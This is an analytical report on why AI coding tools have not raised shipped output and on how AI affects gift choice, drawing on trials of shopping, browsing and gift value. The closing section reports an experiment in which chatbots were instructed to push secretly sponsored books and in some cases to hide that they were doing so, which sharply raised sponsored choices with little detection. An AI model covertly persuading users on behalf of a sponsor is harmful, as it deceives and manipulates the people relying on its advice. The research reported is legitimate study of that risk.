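Chen and Stratton conclude that "code review becomes the bottleneck", and the backlog does grow. Suppose a company used to open 10 pull requests a day and merge each one after 7 days, so about 70 were open at any time. If it now opens 23% more and takes 10.5 days to merge each one, about 129 are open.

But a longer queue mostly delays output. If the company eventually merges every pull request, it still merges 12.3 a day instead of 10, only three and a half days later than it would have. For the number of completed features to stay flat, something else must also happen. Developers may spend the time they saved on reviews and corrections, each feature may take more pull requests, or the extra requests may be for work that nobody tracks as a feature.

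Other evidence suggests that review is only part of the explanation. LeadDev reports a University of Chicago study in which companies that made Cursor's agent their default merged 39% more pull requests, with no significant rise in changes they later had to undo. The study compared only 24 such companies with eight others, but more code got through review in those 24. Jellyfish, describing a preliminary version of Chen and Stratton's paper that covered 500 companies, reported no significant increase in features shipped, even though its own data showed pull requests moving faster. If so, output was already flat before review slowed down.

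Jellyfish suggests other places the time could go, including extra testing and tidying up old code. It also thinks many companies use AI for low-risk maintenance but not for the features customers are waiting for. Requirements, design decisions and coordination between teams can hold up a feature long before anyone reviews its code. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a similar explanation from Demirer and colleagues, who blame human processes that haven't changed along with the tools.

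Demirer and colleagues also built a model of how a gain shrinks from one stage to the next. At each stage, people combine what arrives from the stage before with their own effort, which the model holds fixed. If A times as much arrives, the output of the stage is multiplied by

[0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The 0.75 reflects how strongly a stage's output depends on what arrives from the previous stage. The exponents come from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. Autocomplete users wrote 3.28 times as many lines. Applying the formula once gives 1.54 times as many files (1.51 measured), and applying it four more times gives 1.09 times as many releases (1.10 measured). In this model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%.

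The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the economists chose the two parameters to match these same estimates. They also call the model highly stylised. The model is more informative about interactive agents, because the economists did not use the results for those agents to fit it. If the agents only produced more lines of code, the model predicts that releases would have risen by about 9%, but the measured rise is 20%. This is probably because agents also help with later stages, for instance by summarising changes for the reviewer.

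The economist Philip Trammell has an explanation that applies even when one programmer works alone with no queue. It underlies the earlier example from Marginal Revolution, in which a programmer debugs faster in code they wrote themselves. If coding and debugging each take half the day, and debugging an AI's code takes twice as long, having the AI write the code saves no time. The link between the two tasks would also explain why employers hire programmers instead of separate coders and debuggers. It implies that automating the second half of the job saves much more time than automating the first, since an AI that also did the debugging would free the whole day.

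Trammell cites a paper by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin as evidence for this. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students understood their code less well after an agent wrote it and then lost most of their lead, which also fits the argument. Weaker understanding probably matters less for routine debugging, which agents now do themselves, than for answering a reviewer who asks why the code works as it does. An author who never worked that out will take longer to answer.

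### Time to adapt

Some economists expect the missing output to appear once companies reorganise. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas accepts that bottlenecks delay the gains but expects restructuring, training and better tools to reveal them fairly soon. Imas suggests companies may be on the falling part of a "productivity J-curve", where measured productivity drops when firms adopt a major new technology and rises later. It drops at first because firms put effort into reorganising that doesn't yet produce anything to sell.

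According to Eastwood, Demirer advises companies to make teams smaller and move people to the later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026. Some projects are already changing how they handle contributions. Ghostty, a terminal program, now automatically closes pull requests from people whom no maintainer has vouched for. Zed, which makes a code editor, built a tool that lets developers review and merge changes inside their conversations with agents, without a pull request.

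Companies can also adapt by checking less. Faros AI, an analytics company, compared periods of low and high AI use at the same organisations and found that 31% more pull requests were merged without any review when AI use was high. Skipping review avoids the queue, but developers will have to spend time later fixing any faults a reviewer would have caught.

Newer tools already do more at the later stages, which is the best evidence that the gains will spread. Interactive agents raised releases by twice as much as autocomplete did. The effect of Claude Code on commits also rose sharply among its earliest users when Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025. However, the companies in Chen and Stratton's data had already moved more people into review and by March 2026 were still not completing significantly more work. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores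 de software por agentes* (2026) reports that Chen and Stratton expect the bottleneck to shrink if AI code starts to need less checking, but that their data show no such improvement yet.

Those data end before the agents of late 2026, and many companies were still learning to use the earlier ones. The gains may also become harder to measure as teams adapt. A project that stops using pull requests drops out of any study that counts them, so researchers could miss some of the teams that have changed the most.

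## Timing everyday choices such as buying a gift

No published trial seems to have timed people choosing gifts with and without AI. Researchers have timed people choosing cars, phones and event tickets. Economists have used browsing records to estimate how much more efficient AI makes people at home, and marketing companies have asked shoppers which parts of shopping they would leave to AI.

### Timed trials of consumer choice

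The clearest speedup comes from a spring 2023 experiment reported in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 90 Americans to choose delivery vehicles for an imaginary business. In each of five rounds, participants chose between two SUVs, and the right answer was the one with more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly assigned them to look up the cars with either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. A round typically took 3.4 minutes with search and 1.6 with AI, which made AI about 2.1 times as fast. With AI, people could ask about both cars and request the arithmetic in one question.

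The AI users did little checking, though. For the last round, the researchers picked a car whose cargo space the model often got wrong, and only 47% of AI users chose correctly, compared with 93% of people using search. Thirty of the 51 AI users asked only one question in that round, and 23 of them acted on a wrong answer. In a second experiment, the researchers coloured the model's least certain figures. More people then asked follow-up questions, and accuracy on the hard pair of cars rose from 26% to more than 50%, but the extra questions took time.

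The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making* describes a larger trial, in which 1,503 Americans used either ChatGPT or Google to pick the best of three smartphones or theme parks on preset criteria. The ChatGPT users finished sooner and were more often right. In the theme park task, 59% of them found the best option, compared with 39% of the Google users. Only 12% of the ChatGPT users visited any other website, compared with 73% of the Google users, so they may again have saved some of that time by checking less.

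These tasks were verifiable because the researchers had decided in advance what counted as the best car or theme park, whereas someone buying a gift has no set measure of the best choice. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, ran an experiment closer to choosing a gift. They asked 362 people from New York and New Jersey to find the live event they would most like to attend in a catalogue of about 4,000. One participant in 20 won either a ticket to the chosen event or cash, which gave participants a reason to choose carefully. One group had menus and a keyword box like Ticketmaster's, another could only type requests to a chatbot, and a third had both.

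| Choice | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUVs, compared on a fixed ratio | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Event tickets, chatbot only | 2.75 | 3.57 | 0.77 |
| Event tickets, chatbot and menus | 2.75 | 2.91 | 0.95 |

The difference in the last row is small enough to be chance, but the chatbot alone clearly made people slower. People using only the chatbot also rated their chosen event lower, at 5.3 out of 7 against 5.9 for the group with menus. They spent 37% of their time writing requests and waiting for replies, compared with 3% for people using menus. Without a list of categories, they looked at fewer kinds of event and often asked for things the catalogue didn't contain. One person searched for food events, but the catalogue had only music, sport and theatre.

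The chatbot did the most harm to people who arrived with no particular event in mind. They valued their choice about $16 less than similar people who used menus. People who already knew what they were looking for did about as well with any of the tools. Gift givers likewise range from those with no idea what to buy to those who have already decided.

This doesn't mean a current assistant would slow gift shopping down, because Allu and Kagan's chatbot could only search one catalogue for events that resembled the request. They found no clear differences between three models, two of them recent, but the models only worded the replies, and the search stayed the same. A general assistant can suggest presents from a description of a person and look for them in many shops. On the other hand, the participants were choosing for themselves, so they already knew the tastes a giver has to guess.

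Other shopping experiments measure different things. Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros to spend on clothing from Amazon and let them keep the change. Those with a chatbot spent more and found the task harder than those with ordinary search, and the items they bought had no better customer ratings. Retailers can run much larger trials, but they care more about sales than shoppers' time. The field experiments in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) track outcomes such as clicks and orders. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), people shopping with Amazon's assistant Rufus took about six minutes on average. Calculating a speedup factor would require knowing how long the same shopping takes without Rufus.

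The timed evidence therefore suggests that AI makes comparing products on stated criteria about twice as fast, with little checking. For choices that depend on taste, the only timed evidence so far is one trial with a limited chatbot, which found no speedup.

### The household browsing study

Blank and colleagues have far more data, though none of it comes from timed tasks. They used browsing records that the measurement company Comscore collected from home computers in over 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. They studied how ChatGPT changed the time people spend online on leisure, such as social media and games, and on "productive" tasks, such as homework, job searches and shopping.

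Comparing households that took up ChatGPT with those that didn't would be misleading. Someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more hours on job sites, and ChatGPT did not cause those extra hours. Blank and colleagues instead used an instrumental variable, something that makes people more likely to adopt ChatGPT but should not otherwise affect how their browsing changes. They chose households' browsing habits in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out:

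1. An AI model listed five main activities for each of about 160,000 websites and judged how many of them ChatGPT could help with. Wikipedia scored five, Amazon two and Facebook none.
2. A household's "exposure" is the share of its 2021 browsing time that it spent on sites scoring four or five. The average was about 11%.
3. The economists compared households of similar age and income in the same area. Those with greater exposure were more likely to have tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024, and their leisure browsing had grown more since 2022.
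4. Dividing the second difference by the first gives the effect per household that adopted ChatGPT.

For example, if one group of households had 2.7 times the exposure of another (one unit on a logarithmic scale), the share that had tried ChatGPT was 1.9 percentage points higher in the more exposed group, and leisure browsing had grown about 2.9% more. If ChatGPT explains all of that extra growth, it must come from the additional adopters. Their leisure browsing would then have risen by about 1.5 in logarithms (0.029 divided by 0.019), to about 4.5 times its earlier level. The same calculation for productive browsing gives a change very close to zero.

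Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made productive tasks faster and that people spent the time saved on leisure. Their records support part of this conclusion. In the half-hours when people used ChatGPT, about 80% of their browsing was on productive sites, a far higher share than in similar households that never used it.

A rise in leisure browsing to 4.5 times its earlier level is hard to believe, however, when ChatGPT itself took up only 0.4% of browsing time at the end of 2024. The main estimates are also very imprecise, even with data from 42,886 households. For leisure browsing, the published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 18 times the earlier level. For productive browsing, the estimate of no change is the middle of an interval that runs from roughly 64% less time to 2.8 times as much.

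The method also depends on 2021 browsing habits affecting later changes in browsing only through ChatGPT. Many high-scoring sites, such as the flashcard site Quizlet, are for students. A teenager who used homework sites in 2021 may have left school by 2024 and have more time for games, with or without ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues adjusted for the broad types of site each household used and found no significant difference in trends during the year before ChatGPT's release. This makes such an explanation less likely, but leaving school could still account for some of the effect.

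The records also leave out phones, so a household that used ChatGPT only on a phone counts as one that never tried it. If exposure also made people more likely to use it on their phones, the true difference in adoption was larger than 1.9 points, and dividing by 1.9 overstates the effect per household.

### From browsing time to efficiency

To estimate efficiency from browsing time, Blank and colleagues first examined how people normally divide extra time online. They used the effects of rain, which keeps people indoors and on their computers, to estimate that a 1% rise in total browsing raises productive browsing by 0.93% and leisure browsing by 1.37%. Productive time therefore normally grows about 0.68 times as fast as leisure time on a logarithmic scale.

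If leisure browsing rose to 4.5 times its earlier level, this rule implies that productive browsing should have risen to about 2.8 times. It barely moved. The model treats the shortfall as a gain in efficiency:

gain = e^(0.678 × 1.512 − 0.011) − 1 = 1.76, or 176%

Here 1.512 and 0.011 are the estimated log changes in leisure and productive time. The calculation assumes that ChatGPT didn't make leisure any more efficient. If it did, leisure may have grown partly because it became more rewarding, and productive tasks need not have become so much faster. The answer then also depends on a parameter, η, that describes how slowly extra time on an activity loses its value. Blank and colleagues could not estimate its average level from their data, so they tried several values:

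| Average η | No gain for leisure | Half the productive gain | The same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 176% | 174% | 174% |
| 0.90 | 176% | 76% | 66% |
| 1.00 | 176% | 29% | 24% |
| 1.07 | 176% | 1% | 1% |

The published range of 76% to 176% comes from the second row. An average η of 0.90 is the midpoint of the values that make productive browsing a necessity and leisure a luxury in the model. The economists call 0.90 a pragmatic choice. Other η values that meet the same condition can give a gain of about 1% from the same browsing data.

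These percentages also can't be read as speedups, even if the model is right, because Blank and colleagues report a "scaled" gain, which describes the change in time spent on a task and not the full change in efficiency. In the model, people who become faster at a task do more of it, so the time they spend on it falls by much less than their efficiency rises. With an average η of 0.90, doubling efficiency cuts the time by only about 11%, other things being equal. Undoing the scaling with their formula turns 76% into a factor of about 32, and 176% into more than 500.

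Neither figure can be right as an average for everything productive that people do online. One of the largest savings the economists suggest is for someone with a leaking tap, who gets a repair guide from ChatGPT in under two minutes instead of browsing for 20 to 30, which is somewhat more than 10 times faster. An average several times higher than that suggests that the estimated rise in leisure is much too large, or that the model doesn't describe how households use their time. The study is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT shifted browsing towards leisure, but it does not give a usable speedup factor.

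It is even less informative about gifts. Shopping is only one of the productive tasks, and people visited sites such as Amazon and eBay less than usual around the times they used ChatGPT. Households that adopted it spent a slightly smaller share of their browsing on shopping sites, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A household that looks for a present, gives up and watches videos would appear more efficient in this model, because it spent less time on a productive task. The data end in 2024, before many of the current shopping tools existed.

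### Which parts of the job people hand over

Shoppers mostly want AI to find and compare products for them. Gartner (2026), which sells business advice to marketers and others, surveyed 322 US consumers in January. While 31% were willing to let AI narrow down their choices of household supplies, no more than 11% were willing to let it decide what to buy, even for such routine goods.

Zeta Global, which PPC Land describes as an AI marketing company, surveyed 2,000 US adults who already use AI for shopping. According to The Paypers, 88% of them use it to compare products, prices or reviews, and 65% use it to discover products or gift ideas. Only 9% would let AI buy holiday gifts within a budget without reviewing each one. Another 50% would allow it if they approved each purchase first, and 40% would rather complete the purchases themselves.

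Shoppers also spend time checking what AI tells them. In Zeta's survey, 94% said they cross-check AI shopping information at least sometimes, and nearly half said they always do. Gartner surveyed 846 consumers in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for a recent purchase, 54% said they had to double-check everything it told them, and 62% said its information had wasted their time.

Checking AI's suggestions can use up much of the time it saves. Suppose someone choosing a present takes 40 minutes to find and compare ideas, and 20 to remember what the person likes, decide and pay. If AI cuts the 40 minutes to 10, the total falls from an hour to 30 minutes, a speedup factor of 2. Ten minutes of checking lowers the factor to 1.5. If the giver then spends another 20 minutes looking round the shops to be sure, the total is back to an hour and there is no speedup.

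In a Gartner survey of 1,004 US consumers in August 2026, 34% were very or extremely willing to use AI for holiday gift recommendations, IT-Online reports. Those who already used AI for holiday ideas consulted an average of 4.48 sources of inspiration, compared with 3.24 for those who did not, which seems to suggest that people keep looking elsewhere even when they use AI.

But consulting more sources doesn't necessarily take more time. Visiting three shop websites for 15 minutes each takes longer than using a chatbot and four websites for five minutes each. The 4.48 sources may also include the chatbot. If so, AI users consulted only about a quarter of a source more than other people, not counting the chatbot.

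The two groups probably also differ in other ways. People who enjoy shopping, or have twenty presents to buy, are likely to use more of everything, including AI. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) shows how large this selection effect could be, using data from a travel website. People who used the site's AI chat were logged in for 253 minutes on average, against 47 for those who didn't, but the chat surely didn't make planning a trip five times slower.

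In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) avoid some of this problem by comparing people with themselves. They linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their browsing at twenty large retailers. On days when an assistant's answer named one of the retailers, people made about as many web searches as usual (3% more, with an interval from 6% fewer to 11% more). They also looked at two or more products in 31% of the store visits that followed, compared with 26% of their other visits. AI didn't replace the rest of their shopping. But people normally search more on days when they want to buy something, so the assistant could still have saved them some searches even though the total was about the same as usual.

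All three companies behind these figures have a commercial interest in the subject. Gartner paid for surveys that support its advice business, and marketers have more reason to buy advice if AI makes shopping more complicated, as Gartner says. Zeta, which paid for its own survey, sells AI marketing, so it benefits from reporting that 92% of AI shoppers trust the recommendations. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, which keeps the size of their panel secret for commercial reasons. The answers showing reluctance may be more believable than those showing enthusiasm, since Zeta gains little from finding that only 9% would let AI buy gifts unsupervised.

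### A trial that would settle it

A trial of gift choice could combine methods from the coding trials and the shopping experiments. Some weeks before Christmas, researchers would recruit people who already plan to buy presents. Each person would list the recipients, set a budget for each, and estimate how long each gift would take to choose. Researchers would then randomly allow or forbid AI for each recipient. METR's trial followed much the same steps with developers' coding tasks.

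Researchers can flip a coin for each name on a giver's list to decide whether the giver may use a chatbot for that present. This lets them compare each giver's times with and without the chatbot, which helps because some people spend ten minutes on a present and others spend a whole weekend. However, an idea the chatbot suggests for one cousin may also suit another whose present should be chosen without it. To see how much this matters, researchers could use a single coin flip for the entire list for half of the participants.

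When AI is allowed, givers should also be able to use shops and ordinary search, because people normally shop that way and Allu and Kagan's participants did worse with only a chatbot. Keeping AI out of the other choices is harder. In one Gartner survey, 72% of consumers said generative AI appears in their internet and app use whether they ask for it or not, so givers would need a browser that hides AI summaries and shopping assistants.

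Researchers should measure the time until the present is ready to give, including any time spent returning a first present and buying another. Software can record time spent searching, chatting and checking on phones and computers, and a short diary each evening can cover visits to shops and conversations with relatives. Researchers should also record the price, because Zac and Gal's participants spent more when they had a chatbot, and a present may be better only because it cost more.

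Each recipient would rate the present soon after opening it and again three months later, without knowing whether AI had helped to choose it. The givers would never see the ratings, so the recipients would have less reason to be polite.

A more demanding test could adapt the method Allu and Kagan used to value tickets. Their participants chose between a ticket and a series of cash amounts from $0 to $50, knowing that one of those choices might be carried out. Researchers could offer to buy back a few randomly chosen presents in the same way, although some givers might object.

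Before the trial starts, the researchers should decide how large a drop in the presents' ratings they would accept, because AI could halve the time givers spend choosing but lead them to pick presents that recipients like much less.

If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.4, the trial would need only about 700 presents, or 175 givers with four recipients each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. The same number would give an 80% chance of detecting a time saving of about 16% if the logarithm of shopping time has a standard deviation of 0.8.

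## Checking whether the gift is any good

Someone who normally spends an hour choosing a present could buy the first thing on the shelf in five minutes. That is a 12-fold speedup without any AI, but it means little unless the present is about as good as one they would have spent an hour choosing. Reviewers checked the code in METR's trials, but nobody reviews a present before it is given, so a study of gifts has to measure quality separately.

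### What a present is worth to the person who gets it

The best-known measure of a gift's quality comes from *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* (Waldfogel, 1993). The paper starts from the idea that a giver with $10 can usually do no better than buy what the recipient would have bought with the same $10. If the recipient values the present at less than it cost, economists call the difference a deadweight loss. A giver can also create value by finding something the recipient would have loved but didn't know about.

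Waldfogel surveyed students at Yale University twice about their Christmas presents. In January 1993, 86 students estimated the total cost of their presents to the givers, and how much they would pay for the same things if they didn't have them. In March, 58 students named the amount of cash they would find equally acceptable for each present. Waldfogel told students in both surveys to ignore sentimental value.

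Value divided by price gives a present's "yield". The average was 66% in the first survey and 87% in the second. People tend to want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so Waldfogel expected the true figure to lie between the two. He concluded that holiday giving destroys between a tenth and a third of the value of gifts. The second survey also shows how the yield varied with the giver:

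| Giver | Presents, excluding cash | Average yield | Share of gifts that were cash or gift certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 31 | 99% | 6% |
| Boyfriend, girlfriend or spouse | 8 | 92% | 0% |
| Parents | 113 | 87% | 10% |
| Sibling | 49 | 86% | 6% |
| Aunt or uncle | 24 | 64% | 14% |
| Grandparent | 15 | 63% | 42% |

Some of these groups are tiny, and two presents that recipients valued at more than three times their price raise the average for friends. Still, the pattern makes sense, because aunts, uncles and grandparents probably know less about a student's tastes, and grandparents gave cash far more often than anyone else.

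### The argument over sentimental value

Other economists soon disputed the result. *Gift-giving and deadweight loss* (Principe and Eisenhauer, 2009) reviews the exchange. Solnick and Hemenway asked a wider group, including members of the public, how much money would make them "equally happy", and found an average yield of 214%. Waldfogel replied that asking each person about only three presents may have led people to pick their favourites, and that they may have counted sentimental value despite the instructions. His own follow-up found 93%. List and Shogren used an auction instead of a survey and got 121% to 135%, though from only 36 students. Ruffle and Tykocinski then found that people give higher valuations when the question says "equally happy" than when it says "indifferent", as Waldfogel's original did.

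All these studies relied on recipients to guess what their presents had cost. Principe and Eisenhauer had 105 students check the real prices of 476 gifts by asking the giver, looking online or visiting the shop. The guesses were almost right on average ($228 against $225), and the yield for presents other than cash and gift cards was 93%. A loss of around 7% seems more believable than a third, but the answer depends on how researchers ask the question.

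This approach leaves out sentimental value, which is much of the reason for giving presents. Principe and Eisenhauer have a reasonable defence. If you value a scarf because your sister gave it to you, you would also have valued a different present from her, perhaps more. So the approach still shows which of her possible presents suits you best.

That defence works less well for AI, because it assumes that a present's sentimental value depends on who gave it, not on what they chose. If the recipient also cares how the giver chose it, using AI could change the sentimental value of the same scarf. Researchers studying AI-assisted giving therefore have to ask recipients about both the present's sentimental value and its value apart from sentiment.

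The two parts might combine as in this invented example. A giver spends $50 on a present and takes an hour to choose it without AI, or half an hour with AI. The recipient values the object at $42, a yield of 84%, and the thought behind it at $20.

| How the giver chose | Object | Thought | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, in an hour | $42 | $20 | $62 |
| With AI, equally good match, recipient doesn't know | $42 | $20 | $62 |
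| With AI, worse match, recipient doesn't know | $37 | $20 | $57 |
| With AI, worse match, recipient knows | $37 | $10 | $47 |
| With AI, better match, recipient knows | $47 | $10 | $57 |

The raw speedup factor is 2 in every row with AI, but it fairly describes only the second row. In the third, the half hour saved costs the recipient $5, and in the fourth it costs $15, which is a poor bargain unless the giver values their time at more than $30 an hour. Another comparison is how long the giver would need with AI to reach $62. If 20 more minutes of looking would turn the $37 object into a $42 one, the third giver needs 50 minutes, and the speedup factor at equal quality is 1.2.

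No published study seems to have filled in a table like this with real recipients. The available evidence covers parts of it.

### How well AI suggestions fit

At the end of 2022, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Does AI Help Reduce Wasteful Holiday Gifting?* asked a panel of academics whether AI was reducing waste by matching people to presents better. About 48% disagreed and about a third agreed. The panelists were mainly thinking of the recommendations in online shops. Waldfogel, who was on the panel, took neither side. He thought the main obstacle was missing data about the recipient, which a retailer can get only with the recipient's consent or by invading their privacy.

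Chatbots made that data easier to supply, since a giver can simply describe the person. For *We tested AI shopping chatbots. This is what we found* (December 2025), reporters at The Minnesota Star Tribune tried this with themselves as the recipients. They gave ChatGPT their age range, their gender, a couple of hobbies and the kinds of present they like and dislike. The suggestions were "OK, if unsurprising" and mostly repeated what the reporters had typed. For a reporter who wanted good outdoor clothes and enjoyed running and fly-fishing, it suggested a running vest, a fly-fishing vest and a guide to the 50 best fly-fishing gifts. Some ideas were plainly wrong. The best surprise was the idea of paying someone's race entry fee.

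Metro.cz's *AI vybrala filmové ponožky a půllitr s věnováním* describes a similar test that a Czech newspaper ran in November 2026. Journalists told a chatbot about two colleagues, asked it to suggest five presents for each, and showed the colleagues the suggestions. The first, who writes about streaming, liked a home-made quiz of film quotations with a joke about the name of his column. He didn't want a *Pulp Fiction* poster or socks based on a film he hadn't heard of. The second, a runner, would have chosen two of his five: a book about running and a beer mug engraved with a joke about his marathons and his favourite lunch place. The journalists had told the chatbot that he wore headscarves and liked beer, but it picked the wrong brand of both. It also suggested a card game he already owned.

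These suggestions look more inventive than the vests, but two people are far too few to show that the models have improved. The prompts also differed, and a chatbot can make better jokes when it has been told a man's favourite lunch place. The misses fit Waldfogel's point about missing data. Someone who had shared an office with the runner for years might have known about the brands, or could have asked.

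A giver's own opinion of the suggestions is weaker evidence. For *I asked ChatGPT and Gemini to find the perfect gifts* (Tom's Guide, 2026), a writer asked both chatbots for seven presents for a father who plays the drums and collects records. Both produced detailed lists tailored to his favourite artists. The writer preferred Gemini's for its engraved drumsticks and custom turntable mat, but the father hadn't seen either list.

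People can also think highly of advice that does not change their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups.

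An AI agent that also buys the gift can fail after choosing it. For Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), journalists gave Meta's AI agent Muse $200 to buy presents for five fictional relatives in November 2026. It made useful suggestions, but it capped athletic shoes at $60 and offered only Skechers, although Nike and Adidas sell plenty of shoes below that price. Amazon blocks the agent. According to etailment's *Meta Muse* (2026), Muse failed at the checkout 11 times before it had bought all five presents, and only two arrived by the deadline. Because the relatives were fictional, the test doesn't show whether anyone would have liked the presents.

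### Close friends and acquaintances

Givers seem more willing to use AI for people they don't know well. In *Gift Giving with AI Assistant*, Ioku and Watamura (2026) asked 567 people online how likely they would be to use recommendations from AI or from a human when choosing a present. Some presents were for a close friend and some for a "hi-bye" friend, someone you greet but hardly know. Participants said they were more likely to use AI recommendations for the hi-bye friend.

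The five studies in *Gift giving in the age of AI* also found that closeness affects whether givers use AI tools. The two reasons they identify are how well givers expect the tool to match the recipient's preferences and how much they expect the present to express about the relationship. Givers were more willing to use AI for a close friend if the friend would know who the present came from, perhaps because a name on the label already expresses some of this. They were also more willing if the tool could hold a conversation. Almost every chatbot can do that now, so some of the reluctance found in 2024 may have faded.

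This division of work is probably sensible. In Waldfogel's table, givers more distant from the recipient chose worst, so AI has more room to help them. A close friend whose presents already have a yield of 99% can gain little from a better match and risks more if the recipient feels let down.

Ioku and Watamura also found that recipients expressed less gratitude when they knew that AI, rather than a human, had recommended the present. This was true for both close friends and acquaintances, so using AI only for acquaintances wouldn't avoid the problem.

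### Is the effort part of the gift?

Petra Moser, one of the economists on the 2022 panel, said that AI recommendations miss the point of giving, which is to think about the other person. The argument is roughly that recipients can't see how much a giver cares, so they look for signs that would be hard to fake. Remembering a remark about a broken teapot and spending a Saturday looking for a replacement is such a sign, because few people would do it for someone they didn't care about. If AI lets anyone find a fitting present in two minutes, a good match is no longer much evidence that the giver cares, so saving the time takes away some of the present's value.

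Economists have made related arguments about presents in general. Principe and Eisenhauer, who found that only seven of the 476 gifts in their survey were cash, cite a theory by Prendergast and Stole that people give objects instead of cash to show they know the recipient's tastes. They also cite Camerer, who argues that accepting an inefficient gift shows willingness to enter a long-term relationship, which accepting a perfectly efficient gift would not show.

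Gift cards are an interesting test because they take little effort but let the recipient choose. The American Economic Association notes that Waldfogel later recommended them as a compromise between cash and a badly chosen present. But Principe and Eisenhauer's students valued gift cards at 86% of their price, compared with 93% for ordinary presents. This is weak evidence because the sample included only 32 cards. The students were supposed to ignore sentiment, so the low figure may reflect the nuisance of having to spend the money in one shop.

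The drop in gratitude that Ioku and Watamura found is the most direct evidence for the argument, but lost effort may not explain it. They compared AI's recommendation with a human's, and asking a friend for an idea can be as quick as asking a chatbot. Recipients may like the thought of two people discussing what would please them, or may dislike AI. The comparison also doesn't show how grateful recipients would be to someone who chose alone.

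Other research suggests that recipients care about what a present means for the relationship, which isn't quite the same as how long the giver spent on it. *The Downside of Generosity* argues that the same mug may seem more valuable from someone who rarely gives presents than from someone who gives them to many people, though the rare giver spent no longer buying it.

Recipients also have to guess how much effort went into a gift, and they can guess wrong. When Metro.cz asked its runner which of the five presents somebody had put the most work into, he chose the engraved mug because he thought you have to struggle a bit to come up with an idea like that, but the chatbot had suggested it.

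So the argument has some support when recipients know about the AI. There is no good evidence that recipients value a present less if they never find out, although a friend who learns later may mind the secrecy more than the chatbot. Which part of the hour AI saves also matters. Few people would feel slighted that the giver hadn't compared delivery charges by hand. The signal is more likely to weaken when AI replaces the giver's thinking about what the person would like. If recipients come to assume over time that any clever present came from a chatbot, people who thought of one themselves will get less credit.

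### Everyone gets the same present

AI may also push people towards the same popular choices. *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two studies. The first used the Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans followed, such as Lady Gaga's or the *New York Times*'s. For each person, GPT-4o chose 50 times between two pages that the person already followed. A generic version was given no information about the person, while a personalised one was given their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. Matz and colleagues compared the results with random picks from each pair.

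Both versions leaned slightly towards more popular pages, by about 0.2 standard deviations for the generic version and less than 0.1 for the personalised one. The personalised version also reduced the range of topics by about 0.3 standard deviations, more than the generic one did. It seems to have identified each person's main interest and repeatedly chosen pages about it.

In the second study, 348 people picked 10 to 15 items from a catalogue of 150 films, books or podcasts, and AI agents picked the same number for them. This time the generic agent's choices were more mainstream than people's own by over two standard deviations. The personalised agent's choices were less mainstream than people's own, the opposite of what the first study found, but they still covered a narrower range than the generic agent's. Giving AI more information about a person therefore seems to make its choices less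 mainstream, perhaps even less mainstream than the person's own, but also less varied.

In both studies, AI chose for the person who would use the item, but the results carry over to presents fairly easily. A giver who types "likes fly-fishing" is asking for fly-fishing presents, and a recipient with one well-known hobby may get several every year. Popularity matters less for a single present, since a bestseller can be a good gift, but it becomes a problem when several relatives ask similar chatbots about the same person. In the Tom's Guide test, two of the seven products on ChatGPT's list, a record-cleaning kit and an album by A Tribe Called Quest, also appeared on Gemini's. If some of the writer's family had used ChatGPT and others Gemini, the father could easily have ended up with two record-cleaning kits.

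### Sponsored suggestions

A shop or an AI company may also want to sell something in particular. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people who regularly read e-books choose a book to keep. They secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored and promoted those books in different ways. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

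| How the sponsored books were promoted | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, near the top of the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first with a neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

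If readers had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but persuasion nearly tripled the share of readers who chose one compared with the search page. The labels hardly helped, as the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. The detection score is the average share of the books a reader named as promoted that really were promoted, with zero for readers who noticed nothing.

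Salvi and colleagues also used a test much like Waldfogel's, offering each reader $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups, so readers who had been talked into a choice valued it about as much as the rest. In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, about 5 percentage points fewer readers kept their book after learning which books were sponsored. People who used any of the chatbots were more satisfied with the experience than those who searched, but no more confident that the book suited them.

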